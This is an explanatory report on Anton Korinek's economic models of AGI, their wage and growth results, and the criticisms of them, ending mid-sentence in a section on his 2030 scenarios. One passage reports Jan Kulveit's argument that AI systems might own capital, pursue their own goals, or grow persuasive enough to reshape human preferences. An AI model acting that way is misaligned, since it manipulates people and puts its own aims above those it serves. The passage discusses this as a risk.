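# Criticisms of Anton Korinek's economics of AGI and his responses

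## Korinek's 2024 model of the transition to AGI

Anton Korinek is an economist who studies how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could do all or most of the work people do now, would affect output, wages and public policy. Critics object that AGI is too speculative to model, that the assumption of full automation leaves out bottlenecks and the demand for human work, and that Korinek's policy agenda comes too early. Each objection concerns an assumption in the model he published in 2024 with the economist Donghyun Suh.

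Korinek began his career studying financial crises. He turned to AI in 2015, when the technology was improving quickly and he had just become a father (Cole, 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). He has been a professor at the University of Virginia since 2018 (Sablik, 2025, *Anton Korinek*, an interview for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond). By June 2025 he had joined an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*). In March 2026 Anthropic announced that he was taking leave from the university to lead its research on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. Transformative AI is a wider term than AGI and covers any AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, even if no system can do everything a person can.

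His employer therefore sells the technology whose effects he models. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that some observers worry corporate backing can distort the work of economists hired by AI companies. The 2024 paper predates both of Korinek's posts at Anthropic, though he and Suh thank seminar participants at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for comments.

### Work as a ranking of tasks

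In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh use a task model, in which the economy produces output by combining many tasks, each done by workers or by capital. Capital here means anything people can build and accumulate for production, such as computers, robots, factories and power plants. Economists had used such models for years to study automation. Korinek and Suh extend them to the extreme case in which machines can do all tasks, or nearly all.

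The tasks in Korinek and Suh's model are much smaller than the duties in a job description. O\*NET, the US database of occupations, lists "teach theories of economics" as one task of an economist. Korinek and Suh break it down into recalling theories, working out a structure, preparing slides, decoding a student's question, reading the expressions on students' faces, grading and so on. They call these small tasks atomistic and assume that the tasks never change, so a new occupation only recombines existing tasks.

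They then rank the tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them, which has little to do with how hard people find the work. Walking on two legs over uneven ground, for example, takes far more computation than adding up a spreadsheet. At any moment, machines can do only the tasks below a certain threshold on this scale, while workers can do all of them. The threshold rises exponentially at a constant rate, which nothing else in the model affects. Korinek and Suh base this pattern on Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years, and on the computation that developers put into leading AI systems, which had been doubling roughly every six months.

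The effect of a rising automation threshold depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If complexity is unbounded, there are always some tasks that machines cannot perform, so full automation, the point at which capital can perform every task, never arrives. Korinek (2023) notes in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* that this is consistent with experience since the Industrial Revolution, in which machines took over simple work and people moved on to more complex work. If complexity is bounded, the threshold passes the most complex human task at a finite date. The argument for a bound is that the brain is a finite computing device. Korinek and Suh analyze both cases without choosing between them.

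The 2024 paper's abstract defines AGI as AI that can perform all tasks that humans can perform, which is the meaning used here unless otherwise noted. The introduction uses a narrower definition, all cognitive tasks, and Korinek's 2023 article similarly refers to any intellectual task. The difference matters for wages. If a machine could do all desk work but plumbing still required people, the results for full automation would not yet apply to the economy as a whole.

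The model also assumes that tasks are gross complements, and much of what follows depends on this assumption. Gross complements substitute poorly for one another, so scarcity of one limits total output. For example, an airline that doubles its fleet without hiring pilots gains few flights. Economists measure how easily tasks substitute for one another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1 for gross complements.

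### Why wages rise and then fall

Let *Y* stand for output, *K* for capital, *L* for labor, *A* for overall productivity and Φ for the share of tasks that machines can do. As long as labor is scarce, firms put all their workers on the tasks that machines cannot do and all their capital on the rest. To keep the formulas short, write θ for (1−σ)/σ, a number that is larger the more poorly tasks substitute for one another. Output is then

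$$Y = \frac{A}{\left[\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi}{K}\right)^{\theta} + (1-\Phi)\left(\frac{1-\Phi}{L}\right)^{\theta}\right]^{1/\theta}}$$

and the wage, which is what one more unit of labor adds to output, is

$$w = A^{-\theta}\left[\frac{(1-\Phi)\,Y}{L}\right]^{1+\theta}$$

Automation raises output, *Y*, because plentiful machines take over work that scarce people were doing. Korinek and Suh call this the productivity effect, and it pushes the wage up. Automation also shrinks 1−Φ, the range of tasks left to people, so the same workers crowd into fewer tasks and each worker adds less. This displacement effect pushes the wage down. With a fixed stock of capital, the productivity effect is stronger at first and the displacement effect is stronger later, so the wage rises to a peak and then falls.

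Wages stop falling and labor stops being scarce once Φ reaches *K*/(*K*+*L*), the point at which each automated task has as much capital as each remaining task has labor. Past that point, some workers do jobs that machines could do equally well, a unit of labor is worth as much as a unit of capital, output is *A*(*K*+*L*), and the wage equals *A*. This threshold depends only on the amount of capital per worker, not on σ. Wages can reach this minimum while machines still cannot do some indispensable tasks, because there are more than enough people to do them.

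### A worked example

The numbers below are this report's own illustration, not Korinek and Suh's. Labor and productivity both equal 1, and σ equals 0.5. As long as labor is scarce, output *Y* is then 1/(Φ²/*K* + (1−Φ)²), and the wage is *Y*²(1−Φ)².

| Capital | Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 3 | 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
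| 3 | 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 9 | 75% | 8.00 | 4.00 | 50% |
| 9 | 100% | 10.00 | 1.00 | 10% |

With capital at 3, the wage peaks when machines can do exactly half the tasks. Raising that share to 75 percent increases output by a third and cuts the wage by more than half, to its floor. At that amount of capital, automation beyond 75 percent adds nothing to output until someone builds more machines.

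If capital triples, the wage with the same 75 percent of tasks automated is 4, because the threshold has moved up to 90 percent and labor is scarce again. The wage still falls back to 1 at full automation, regardless of the capital stock.

The contrast is sharper close to full automation. With 75 percent of tasks automated, unlimited capital would push the wage towards a ceiling of 16. With 99 percent automated, the ceiling is 10,000. At 100 percent, the wage is 1. No real economy has unlimited capital, but these figures help show what is in dispute. The model's implications for wages in a highly automated economy depend almost entirely on whether people still do a small share of tasks, and on how much capital they have accumulated by then.

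### The race between automation and capital

In practice, the capital stock grows, because automation raises the return on capital and leads households to save and invest more. The extra capital makes the remaining human work relatively scarcer and better paid. Wages therefore rise if investment keeps up with automation, but fall if automation moves faster and labor becomes abundant relative to capital.

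Korinek and Suh derive formulas for the speeds of automation at which its effect on wages changes, assuming that task complexity has no upper bound. With the parameter values from their simulations, these speeds are 9 and 18 percent of the remaining tasks per year. Up to 9 percent, faster automation means faster wage growth. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow in the long run, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, investment cannot keep pace, and wages fall to the floor and stay there. In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, Korinek and Suh write that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough.

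Once machines can do every task, the wage equals *A* regardless of how patient households are or how much they save. In the bounded case, full automation happens in finite time.

The baseline model's simplifications limit how literally to take this result. One representative household supplies all the labor and owns all the capital, so a fall in wages leaves it no worse off overall. The result is alarming only because many real workers own little capital. The baseline also treats all workers as identical. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ, automation divides the workforce into a shrinking group at the top whose pay keeps growing and a majority whose pay drops to the floor.

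More important, the baseline holds *A* constant. In an extension, Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well as production. Automated research raises *A*, and since *A* is the wage floor, wages recover. In a simplified version of that extension, output and wages grow without limit within a finite time once automation has gone far enough. Scarce land or minerals, however, hold back growth and lower wages. Korinek and Suh think both forces will probably matter eventually, but they say a model with both is beyond the paper's scope. The long-run path of wages after AGI is therefore less certain than the headline result suggests. The baseline shows only that, without rising productivity, a worker whom a machine can fully replace earns no more than the machine.

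### Four scenarios and their dates

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths, all starting with machines able to do about 61 percent of tasks and workers earning 66 percent of income. The starting wage works out to about 1.40 in the model's units and the floor is 0.5, so a wage "collapse" means a loss of nearly two thirds.

In the business-as-usual scenario, task complexity is unbounded, and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages rise at nearly the same rate, much as they have in rich countries over the past century.

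In the baseline AGI scenario, complexity is bounded and full automation takes 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before full automation is reached, while growth accelerates towards a steady 18 percent a year. In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes only five years. Wages collapse after about three years, and growth accelerates sooner than in the baseline.

In the fourth path, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, perhaps most cognitive work, but a long tail remains that machines cannot take over, for example because of law or custom. Wages collapse early here too, because there has been no time to build enough capital. Investment then catches up, and around year 9 labor is scarce again and wages start to climb. To people living through them, the first years of this scenario would look much like the approach of AGI, although the long-run outcome for workers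 is close to the opposite.

The growth rates follow from the chosen parameters. The 18 percent growth rate comes from taking a return on capital of 50 percent a year, subtracting 10 points for depreciation and 4 for households' impatience, and dividing by 2, a parameter for how much households dislike uneven consumption. With a return of 30 percent, the same formula gives 8 percent growth. The finding that growth speeds up depends less on these parameters than the size of the increase does, because the supply of workers no longer limits what capital can produce once it can do every task.

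Korinek and Suh based the lengths of their AGI scenarios, 5 and 20 years, on one researcher's guess rather than on their economic analysis. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that he had changed his mind about whether AI would surpass people. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* gives his new estimate as a tentative 5 to 20 years; he had previously thought it might take up to 50. Korinek and Suh used the two ends of the new range.

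In the 2023 article, which presents three of the four scenarios, Korinek called himself highly uncertain, gave each of the three a probability above 10 percent, and described the results as "an illustration of possibilities" rather than a precise prediction. He also listed reasons why AGI might spread more slowly than the technology allows, including regulation, friction inside organisations and chip shortages. By October 2024, in slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), he had shortened the fast scenario to three to five years and still gave every scenario a probability above 10 percent. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton also now considers superintelligence closer than he ever believed. Korinek's team at Anthropic has since built a separate model with scenarios for the US economy of 2030, which the company presents in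 *Scenarios for our Economic Future*.

### What each objection attacks

The objection that AGI is too speculative to model applies to two assumptions about the threshold, that it keeps rising exponentially and that the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit for it to pass. The 20-year and 5-year scenarios need both assumptions, while business as usual needs only the first because it sets no such limit.

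Critics who point to bottlenecks and human services dispute full automation. They expect people to keep some tasks because machines cannot do them, because an essential input stays scarce, or because customers and societies want a person to do them (Korinek and Suh's "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge). They have less reason to dispute the algebra. As the worked example shows, a small set of tasks left to people can support a high wage when tasks are gross complements and capital is plentiful. The disagreement is therefore about how large that set is and whether it lasts.

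Critics who call Korinek's work premature object to basing present-day policy on his scenarios, not to his equations. They also question his assumption that an outcome with a probability somewhere above 10 percent, on a date taken from a computer scientist, is enough reason for governments to start preparing.

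## The objection that AGI is too speculative to model

Economists who regard AGI as too speculative to model usually start from what existing AI can do and estimate how far businesses will adopt it. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won that year's Nobel prize in economics, made such an estimate and cited Korinek and Suh's paper as an example of much larger estimates. Korinek answered such doubts in a talk and an interview in 2025, without mentioning Acemoglu.

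### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Acemoglu also uses a task model, but he considers only the next ten years. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. It implies that if AI makes some tasks cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

He took the inputs from earlier studies. AI could affect about 20 percent of US work, weighting each occupation by its share of total wages. Businesses could profitably use AI for 23 percent of that, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. In experiments, AI cut labor costs by an average of 27 percent. Because labor is only part of the cost of production, this lowers total costs by 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a 0.66 percent gain in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor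 and capital) over the decade.

Acemoglu then lowers this estimate to 0.53 percent because the experiments covered tasks that AI can learn easily, since success is easy to measure. He assumes gains on harder tasks are about a quarter as large. With that adjustment, GDP rises by at most 0.9 percent in ten years. His most generous calculation, which leaves out the adjustment and allows for more investment, gives about 1.6 percent.

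Acemoglu's paper mentions AGI only as something that "some experts" believe could be close. In a footnote, he writes that Korinek and Suh "predict" GDP growth of 100 percent over ten years in their baseline and consider 300 percent possible, while in the main text he calls more moderate forecasters "more grounded". "Predict" is too strong, since Korinek had presented the scenarios as illustrations. Acemoglu leaves out radical effects because of the time frame. He thinks it unlikely, for example, that AI will transform scientific research within ten years.

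Acemoglu's result depends heavily on his inputs. If AI could affect half of all tasks, half of those were worth automating and the saving were 30 percent, the same multiplication would give 7.5 percent. That is more than ten times his estimate, but still far from a doubling of output. The growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios comes mostly from building ever more machines to do people's work, whereas Acemoglu allows for only a modest rise in capital. His figure is a reasonable estimate for AI used as a tool, but it does not show what would follow from AGI.

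Acemoglu himself has since distinguished how much AGI would matter from how soon it will come. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports him saying in June 2026 that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". He doubted that this was near, because current models cannot read a room or connect distant ideas, and they fail where human judgment matters most. He also called about 80 percent of the discussion of AI "brainless", by which he meant speculative or close to fictional.

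### Korinek's answers

Korinek bases his argument that AGI is possible on a comparison with the brain. He told Sablik that if brains are complicated neural networks, and artificial networks can already do impressive things, it is natural to ask whether they will eventually do everything else that brains do. The bounded version of the 2024 model rests on a similar idea. The comparison is a good reason not to rule AGI out, but it doesn't show when AGI would arrive or what it would cost. The cost matters because a machine that matched the brain but cost more than a worker's wage would not replace anyone.

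Korinek gives weight to AI companies' predictions about timing. In the same interview, in September 2025, he said that economists should not discount the worries of a leading laboratory's head about 20 percent unemployment within one to five years. His own best guess was that the laboratories' public timelines were "not too wrong". These companies see their systems before anyone else does, but they also benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Korinek already sat on the advisory council of Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a forecast much like the one Korinek described.

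Other forecasts vary widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, prediction markets and projections from computing power put AGI in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of experts, the median date for AI that outperforms people at all tasks is 2047, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey from the year before. The same experts put the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the technology, at 2116. Of these events, full automation is the closest to the end point of Korinek and Suh's model, which their AGI scenarios reach in 5 or 20 years.

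Korinek concludes from the uncertainty about AGI that governments should prepare for several outcomes, whereas a skeptic could conclude that nobody knows enough to build a model. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an April 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he set out three scenarios: a productivity boost like that of the internet, AGI within 10 to 20 years, and AGI within two to five. He told Sablik that scenario planning means having a plan ready for the more radical outcomes and carrying out the right plan once it is clearer how AI has advanced.

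Korinek also attributes his colleagues' reluctance to habit. Economists have spent two centuries rebutting the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that the amount of work is fixed, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. He thinks this habit makes it hard for them to change their minds if machines do begin to cause lasting unemployment. He may be right about the profession, but that is not evidence that AGI is coming. The explanation also fits Acemoglu poorly, since his earlier research found that industrial robots had harmed the workers they affected.

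### How much to spend on an uncertain scenario

Scenario planning answers part of the objection. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and Korinek does not have to show that AGI is likely to justify some preparation. But without probabilities, it is harder to justify a particular amount. If a program would prevent $20 billion in losses from a wage collapse, the chance of a collapse has to be above 5 percent for the program to be worth $1 billion, and above 20 percent for it to be worth $4 billion. The three scenarios in the San Francisco talk came without probabilities, so a government could not use them to decide whether to spend the $4 billion.

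Korinek had been a little more specific in 2023 and 2024, when he gave every scenario a probability above 10 percent. That would justify the program at $1 billion but not necessarily at $4 billion. He also spoke approvingly to Sablik of a calculation by the Stanford economist Chad Jones that society should spend more than 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing existential risks from AI. Any such figure depends on an assumption about how large the risk is.

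*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), which concerns a different model in which AI erodes shared human knowledge, argues that researchers should measure the key parameters before they assign probabilities to scenarios. Until then, they should report what each outcome depends on instead of a single figure. This is sound advice for researchers, but a legislature has to set a budget anyway, and whatever it spends implies some view of how likely each scenario is.

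A government that waits for clearer evidence could still put the wrong plan into effect, because the early years of Korinek and Suh's long-tail scenario resemble the approach of AGI. Scenario planning works best for measures that cost little now but would take a long time to set up later, such as the basic income system that Korinek suggested having in place before anyone needs it.

### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

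A March 2026 survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, supplied some of the missing probabilities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organizations, and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They also surveyed 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average to answer.

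Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They estimated the probability of each scenario and forecast the US economy overall and under each one. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today.

On average, the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 14 percent, moderate progress 47 percent and slow progress 39 percent. Superforecasters put rapid progress at just under 13 percent. The economists therefore took the possibility of very capable AI seriously. Their 14 percent is close to Korinek's "above 10 percent", although rapid progress in AI is not the same as a collapse in wages.

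The table gives each group's median forecasts on the assumption that rapid progress occurs.

| Measure | Recent level | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 62.6% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 71.2% | 80% | 80% | 75% |

Economists expect labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists also expect labor's share of income to drop from 55 to 45 percent by 2050, but unemployment to reach only 6 percent.

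These changes would be large, but far short of growth of 18 percent a year. The economists' most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and the personal computer did. Others pointed to an aging population or to shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, adds that several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

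Karger and colleagues also examined why the forecasts differ. Most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes in their survey came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. So even if Korinek could prove that such AI was close, many economists would still reject his growth rates. The finding is evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, though Acemoglu describes his own doubts that way.

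However, the survey does not settle what would happen at full automation. Its rapid scenario covers most tasks but not all, and in Korinek and Suh's model wages depend on whether the last few tasks are automated. The scenario also describes what AI can do, not how widely businesses use it. The sample included few eminent economists, with only two of the 69 respondents coming from the group that included Nobel laureates.

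The median forecasts also leave out considerable uncertainty. The economists' combined forecasts for the rapid scenario imply about a one in seven chance that participation falls below 45 percent by 2050, an outcome much closer to Korinek's concerns than the median forecast is.

### Whether property and institutions would survive

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that models like Korinek's are too conventional. In an online discussion of Acemoglu's work, one commenter objected that Korinek and Suh let wages collapse in their model without asking whether society would hold together if pay fell below what people need to live.

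This is a fair criticism of the 2024 paper, in which the single household can live off its capital when wages fall and never risks losing it. Acemoglu takes the danger seriously, and told Lichtenberg that revolutions have followed wherever 30 or 40 percent of new graduates could not find jobs. The scenarios that Korinek's team at Anthropic published in 2026 have a similar gap. They leave out political obstacles, recessions, catastrophic risks from AI and advances in robotics, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*.

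Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues at length that most economic modeling of a world after AGI is irrelevant or misleading because it keeps assumptions that AGI could overturn. Economists usually assume that only people consume, that people's preferences are fairly stable and that property rights are secure. But AI systems might own capital and spend money on their own goals, or become so persuasive that they reshape what people want. And property rights are often just database entries, which have value only as long as a state enforces them.

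Kulveit nevertheless names Korinek as the main example of an economist who avoids these mistakes, and cites Acemoglu's 2024 paper as an example of making them. This is generous if judged by Korinek's 2024 model alone, but it fits his broader work better. He told Sablik that human consumption might become a less important part of the economy, in which case governments might have to tax the capital behind AI systems. He also called for ways of governing "unprecedented power concentration". But most of his proposals depend on governments to act, so they assume that governments will still be able to tax the owners of AI.

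### Capabilities and employment in late 2026

Recent evidence on what AI can do favors Korinek. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Because these are whole projects that clients paid for, the increase weakens Acemoglu's argument that AI does well mainly on easy, well-defined tasks. The model still failed on more than half of the projects, and the index does not cover physical work.

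Employment figures look much more ordinary. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) puts US unemployment in November at 4.0 percent. Korinek accepts that the effects have not arrived, telling Cole in September 2026, "From big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet."

In the April 2025 talk, Korinek said that his median expectation was for AI agents to noticeably affect productivity and the labor market within 12 months, and that the productivity gain would show up in macroeconomic statistics. This forecast was wrong, though he had stressed that he had little confidence in it. The error is also a reason to be cautious about the AI labs' timelines, which he had treated as roughly right.

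Korinek attributes AI's weak effects so far to companies still working out how to use it and to the difficulty of measuring productivity in office work. In the 2025 talk he also pointed out that the AI sector is growing very fast from a small base. A hypothetical sector that makes up 0.1 percent of the economy and triples every year would add only 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year but more than 5 points in the fourth. Weak effects today are therefore equally compatible with an enormous change soon and with no such change, so this argument cannot show that Korinek is right.

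Korinek's research has moved towards more extreme possibilities. He told Cole that, according to his latest paper, fully automating AI research could lead to an explosion of growth "within as little as three years". The result depends on full automation, and today's employment figures are little help in predicting whether anyone will achieve it.

Korinek expects better evidence soon. In September 2026 he told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI's capabilities increase, how fast it spreads through the economy and how much it raises productivity where businesses use it. But other economic shocks could obscure the early signs, and his team's scenarios diverge sharply only closer to 2030.

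## The objection that bottlenecks and human services will keep people in work

Economists give four reasons why people could keep well-paid work even if AI improves as quickly as Korinek thinks possible. Tasks that machines do badly could hold back the whole economy, physical work could limit what extra intelligence is worth, automation could create new tasks for people, and customers could insist on dealing with a person. Korinek and Suh anticipated several of these arguments in 2024. In September 2026 Korinek and four co-authors built some of them into a new model, though only for the years to 2030.

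### Hard tasks and slow growth

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply the bottleneck argument to growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call the tasks that machines do badly "weak links". Their model also treats tasks as gross complements, but it sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.3, whereas Korinek and Suh's simulations use 0.5. If machines supplied unlimited amounts of nine tenths of all tasks, measured by cost, while the remaining tenth stayed the same, output would rise tenfold with σ at 0.5 but less than threefold with σ at 0.3.

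Jones and Tonetti base their projections on US history. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when each task was automated, and they call this measurement "heroic".

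They then project two futures. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, annual growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

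Jones and Tonetti cite Korinek and Suh among the economists who have shown that explosive growth is possible, and it is also possible in their own model. They differ from Korinek mainly on timing, which they derive from the past rather than assume. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that growth cannot speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, people still decide which matrix to invert, even though computers do the inversion very quickly.

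If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. Almost all income then goes to workers. This is an extreme case of Baumol's cost disease, in which work that is hard to make more productive takes up a growing share of spending. In the slower of the two projections, it would take about 75 years to tell from growth rates whether machines will ever take over the last tasks.

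*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) sets out several replies to Jones and Tonetti. In their model, new ideas improve all tasks at once, but businesses have good reason to direct research at their bottlenecks. AI systems might also act as digital workers, whose number would grow with investment instead of with the population. And decades of data may be a poor guide if AI changes how research works. These replies give reasons to doubt the slow projection, although a large reward for automating a task does not guarantee that anyone will succeed.

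### When the bottleneck is not human work

A bottleneck helps workers only if it consists of work that people do. Korinek and Suh show this by adding an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to their model and giving it 10 percent of income. When they rerun the business-as-usual scenario, in which wages would otherwise keep rising, wages peak after about 10 years. After 25 years labor is no longer scarce, even though some tasks are never automated. The fixed input lowers the return on new machines, which slows investment until automation outpaces it.

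The result shows that a limit on AI does not necessarily protect jobs. It is harder to say when such a limit would matter. Korinek and Suh expect chips and chip factories to run short first, and people can build more of both. This version of their model also holds overall productivity constant, which rules out learning to produce more from the same minerals.

### Physical work and the value of intelligence

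In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), AI researcher Konrad Kording and economist Ioana Marinescu list Korinek's model among several that apply one pattern of substitution to the whole economy. They instead divide the economy into an intelligence sector, where AI easily replaces people, and a physical sector, where machines replace them much less easily. The physical sector includes surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as well as manual work, because someone has to be in the room.

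Kording and Marinescu assume that the intelligence and physical sectors complement each other, so each further increase in intelligence adds less to output. For instance, better teaching materials help pupils only as far as a classroom teacher can use them. In their model, people move into physical work as AI takes over intelligence work.

That does not guarantee high wages. With a fixed stock of AI, wages in the model first rise and then fall as automation spreads, much as they do in Korinek and Suh's model. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise and eventually level off without falling. Kording and Marinescu argue for diminishing returns partly by citing evidence that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful. But differences between individuals are weak evidence of what millions of fast AI workers could add.

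Physical work also protects jobs only while robotics lags behind AI at cognitive work. Korinek and Suh think advances in robotics make it likely that AI will affect non-routine manual jobs much as it affects cognitive ones. If so, physical work would only delay full automation.

### New jobs made of old tasks

Acemoglu and the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo have long argued that automation also creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) summarize the pair's historical estimates in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. From 1947 to 1987, new tasks roughly kept pace with those that machines took over, but from 1987 to 2017 there was about one new task for every two automated.

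Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old atomistic tasks. Their example is prompt engineering. A prompt engineer decides what result is wanted, writes a request to an AI system, reads and judges the answer, and perhaps tries again. People did all these things long before chatbots existed. A machine that could do every atomistic task could therefore do any new job as soon as someone invented it.

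This answers the argument for a world with AGI, but not for the years before it. As long as machines cannot do some tasks, new jobs that depend on those tasks can employ many people. Jones and Tonetti also leave new tasks out of their model, but their reason is that adding a task could lower output if every task is essential. They instead treat an invention as a new way of doing an old task.

### Paying for a person

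The argument about human service is that people may prefer a human for some jobs, whatever machines can do. A congregation might want a human priest even if a robot gave better sermons. Korinek and Suh accept that enough such "nostalgic" jobs would keep labor scarce and wages growing even if full automation were technically possible.

They illustrate this with a government that limits automation in the baseline AGI scenario so that wages grow as fast as possible. The limit has no effect until year 14, after which wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The limit reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy loses almost all the output that full automation would have added.

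Korinek and Suh also give two reasons why a preference for human workers might not last, both from earlier work by Korinek and Juelfs. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving cases to people. And robots might become so lifelike that customers could not tell them from people. A robot priest could even make deliberate mistakes to pass as human. The second reason is weaker, because a law could require businesses to disclose when they use a robot.

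Restrepo answers the same argument in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) by saying that enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI with the skills of the world's best therapists were always available. His answer is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but less so for a religious service or a live concert, where a person's presence is part of what people want.

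### Where wages end up in Restrepo's model

Restrepo, who like Korinek has sat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, asks what work people would still do in an economy with AGI. He calls work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food and advancing science. All other work is supplementary, so the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests that hospitality, the arts, customer support and even the work of judges could be supplementary.

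He assumes that AGI can do any work with a finite amount of computation, and that computing power grows without limit. If only people did a bottleneck task, its value would keep rising until it was worth using computers instead. The economy therefore eventually automates all bottlenecks, though people may still do some supplementary work.

A worker's wage converges to the value of the computing power needed to replace them at the most computation-heavy task they can do. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work took computing power that could otherwise produce $40 of output, the nurse would earn $40 an hour, however rich the economy became. People who do supplementary work that machines have not taken over earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate their work too.

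Labor's share of income converges to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 10²⁸ for eight billion people. By one estimate, the economy could eventually have enough computing power for 10⁵⁴ operations per second.

Total wages nevertheless never fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo reasons that some workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much. He adds that this guarantee fails if people in the zone have to compete with the AGI economy for land or other finite resources. His result can be reconciled with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two use different baselines. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse from the higher level that people earn while they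 are scarce and have machines to work with. They fall to *A*, which is also what workers with no capital would earn.

The strongest objection to his result is that it assumes every task can be done with a finite amount of computing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labor persists, even with unlimited computing power, if there is at least one essential physical task that computation cannot replicate.

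### Korinek's scenarios for 2030

Jones, whose work with Tonetti is the main case for slow growth, also co-authored the September 2026 paper. Korinek and colleagues compare three scenarios, which they call modest, substantial and extreme, with the path the economy would have taken without AI. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

The model includes much of what the critics say Korinek's earlier work lacked. AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4 percent of US workers. Workers in other occupations, such as electricians and construction workers, keep all their tasks. Businesses also use AI for only part of what it can do, and automation creates new tasks for humans in two of the three scenarios. The elasticity of 0.5 is less of a concession to the critics, since it matches the 2024 simulations and is higher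 than Jones and Tonetti's.

Korinek and colleagues leave rapid advances in robotics out of their scenarios, which is largely why the scenarios stop at 2030. They do not claim that robots will never do physical work. AI can also spread quickly in their scenarios. In mid-2026 businesses use AI for about 10 percent of the work it could do, and in the extreme scenario this rises to 60 percent in three and a half years.

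The gain in productivity comes from a multiplication much like Acemoglu's. For the substantial scenario it is

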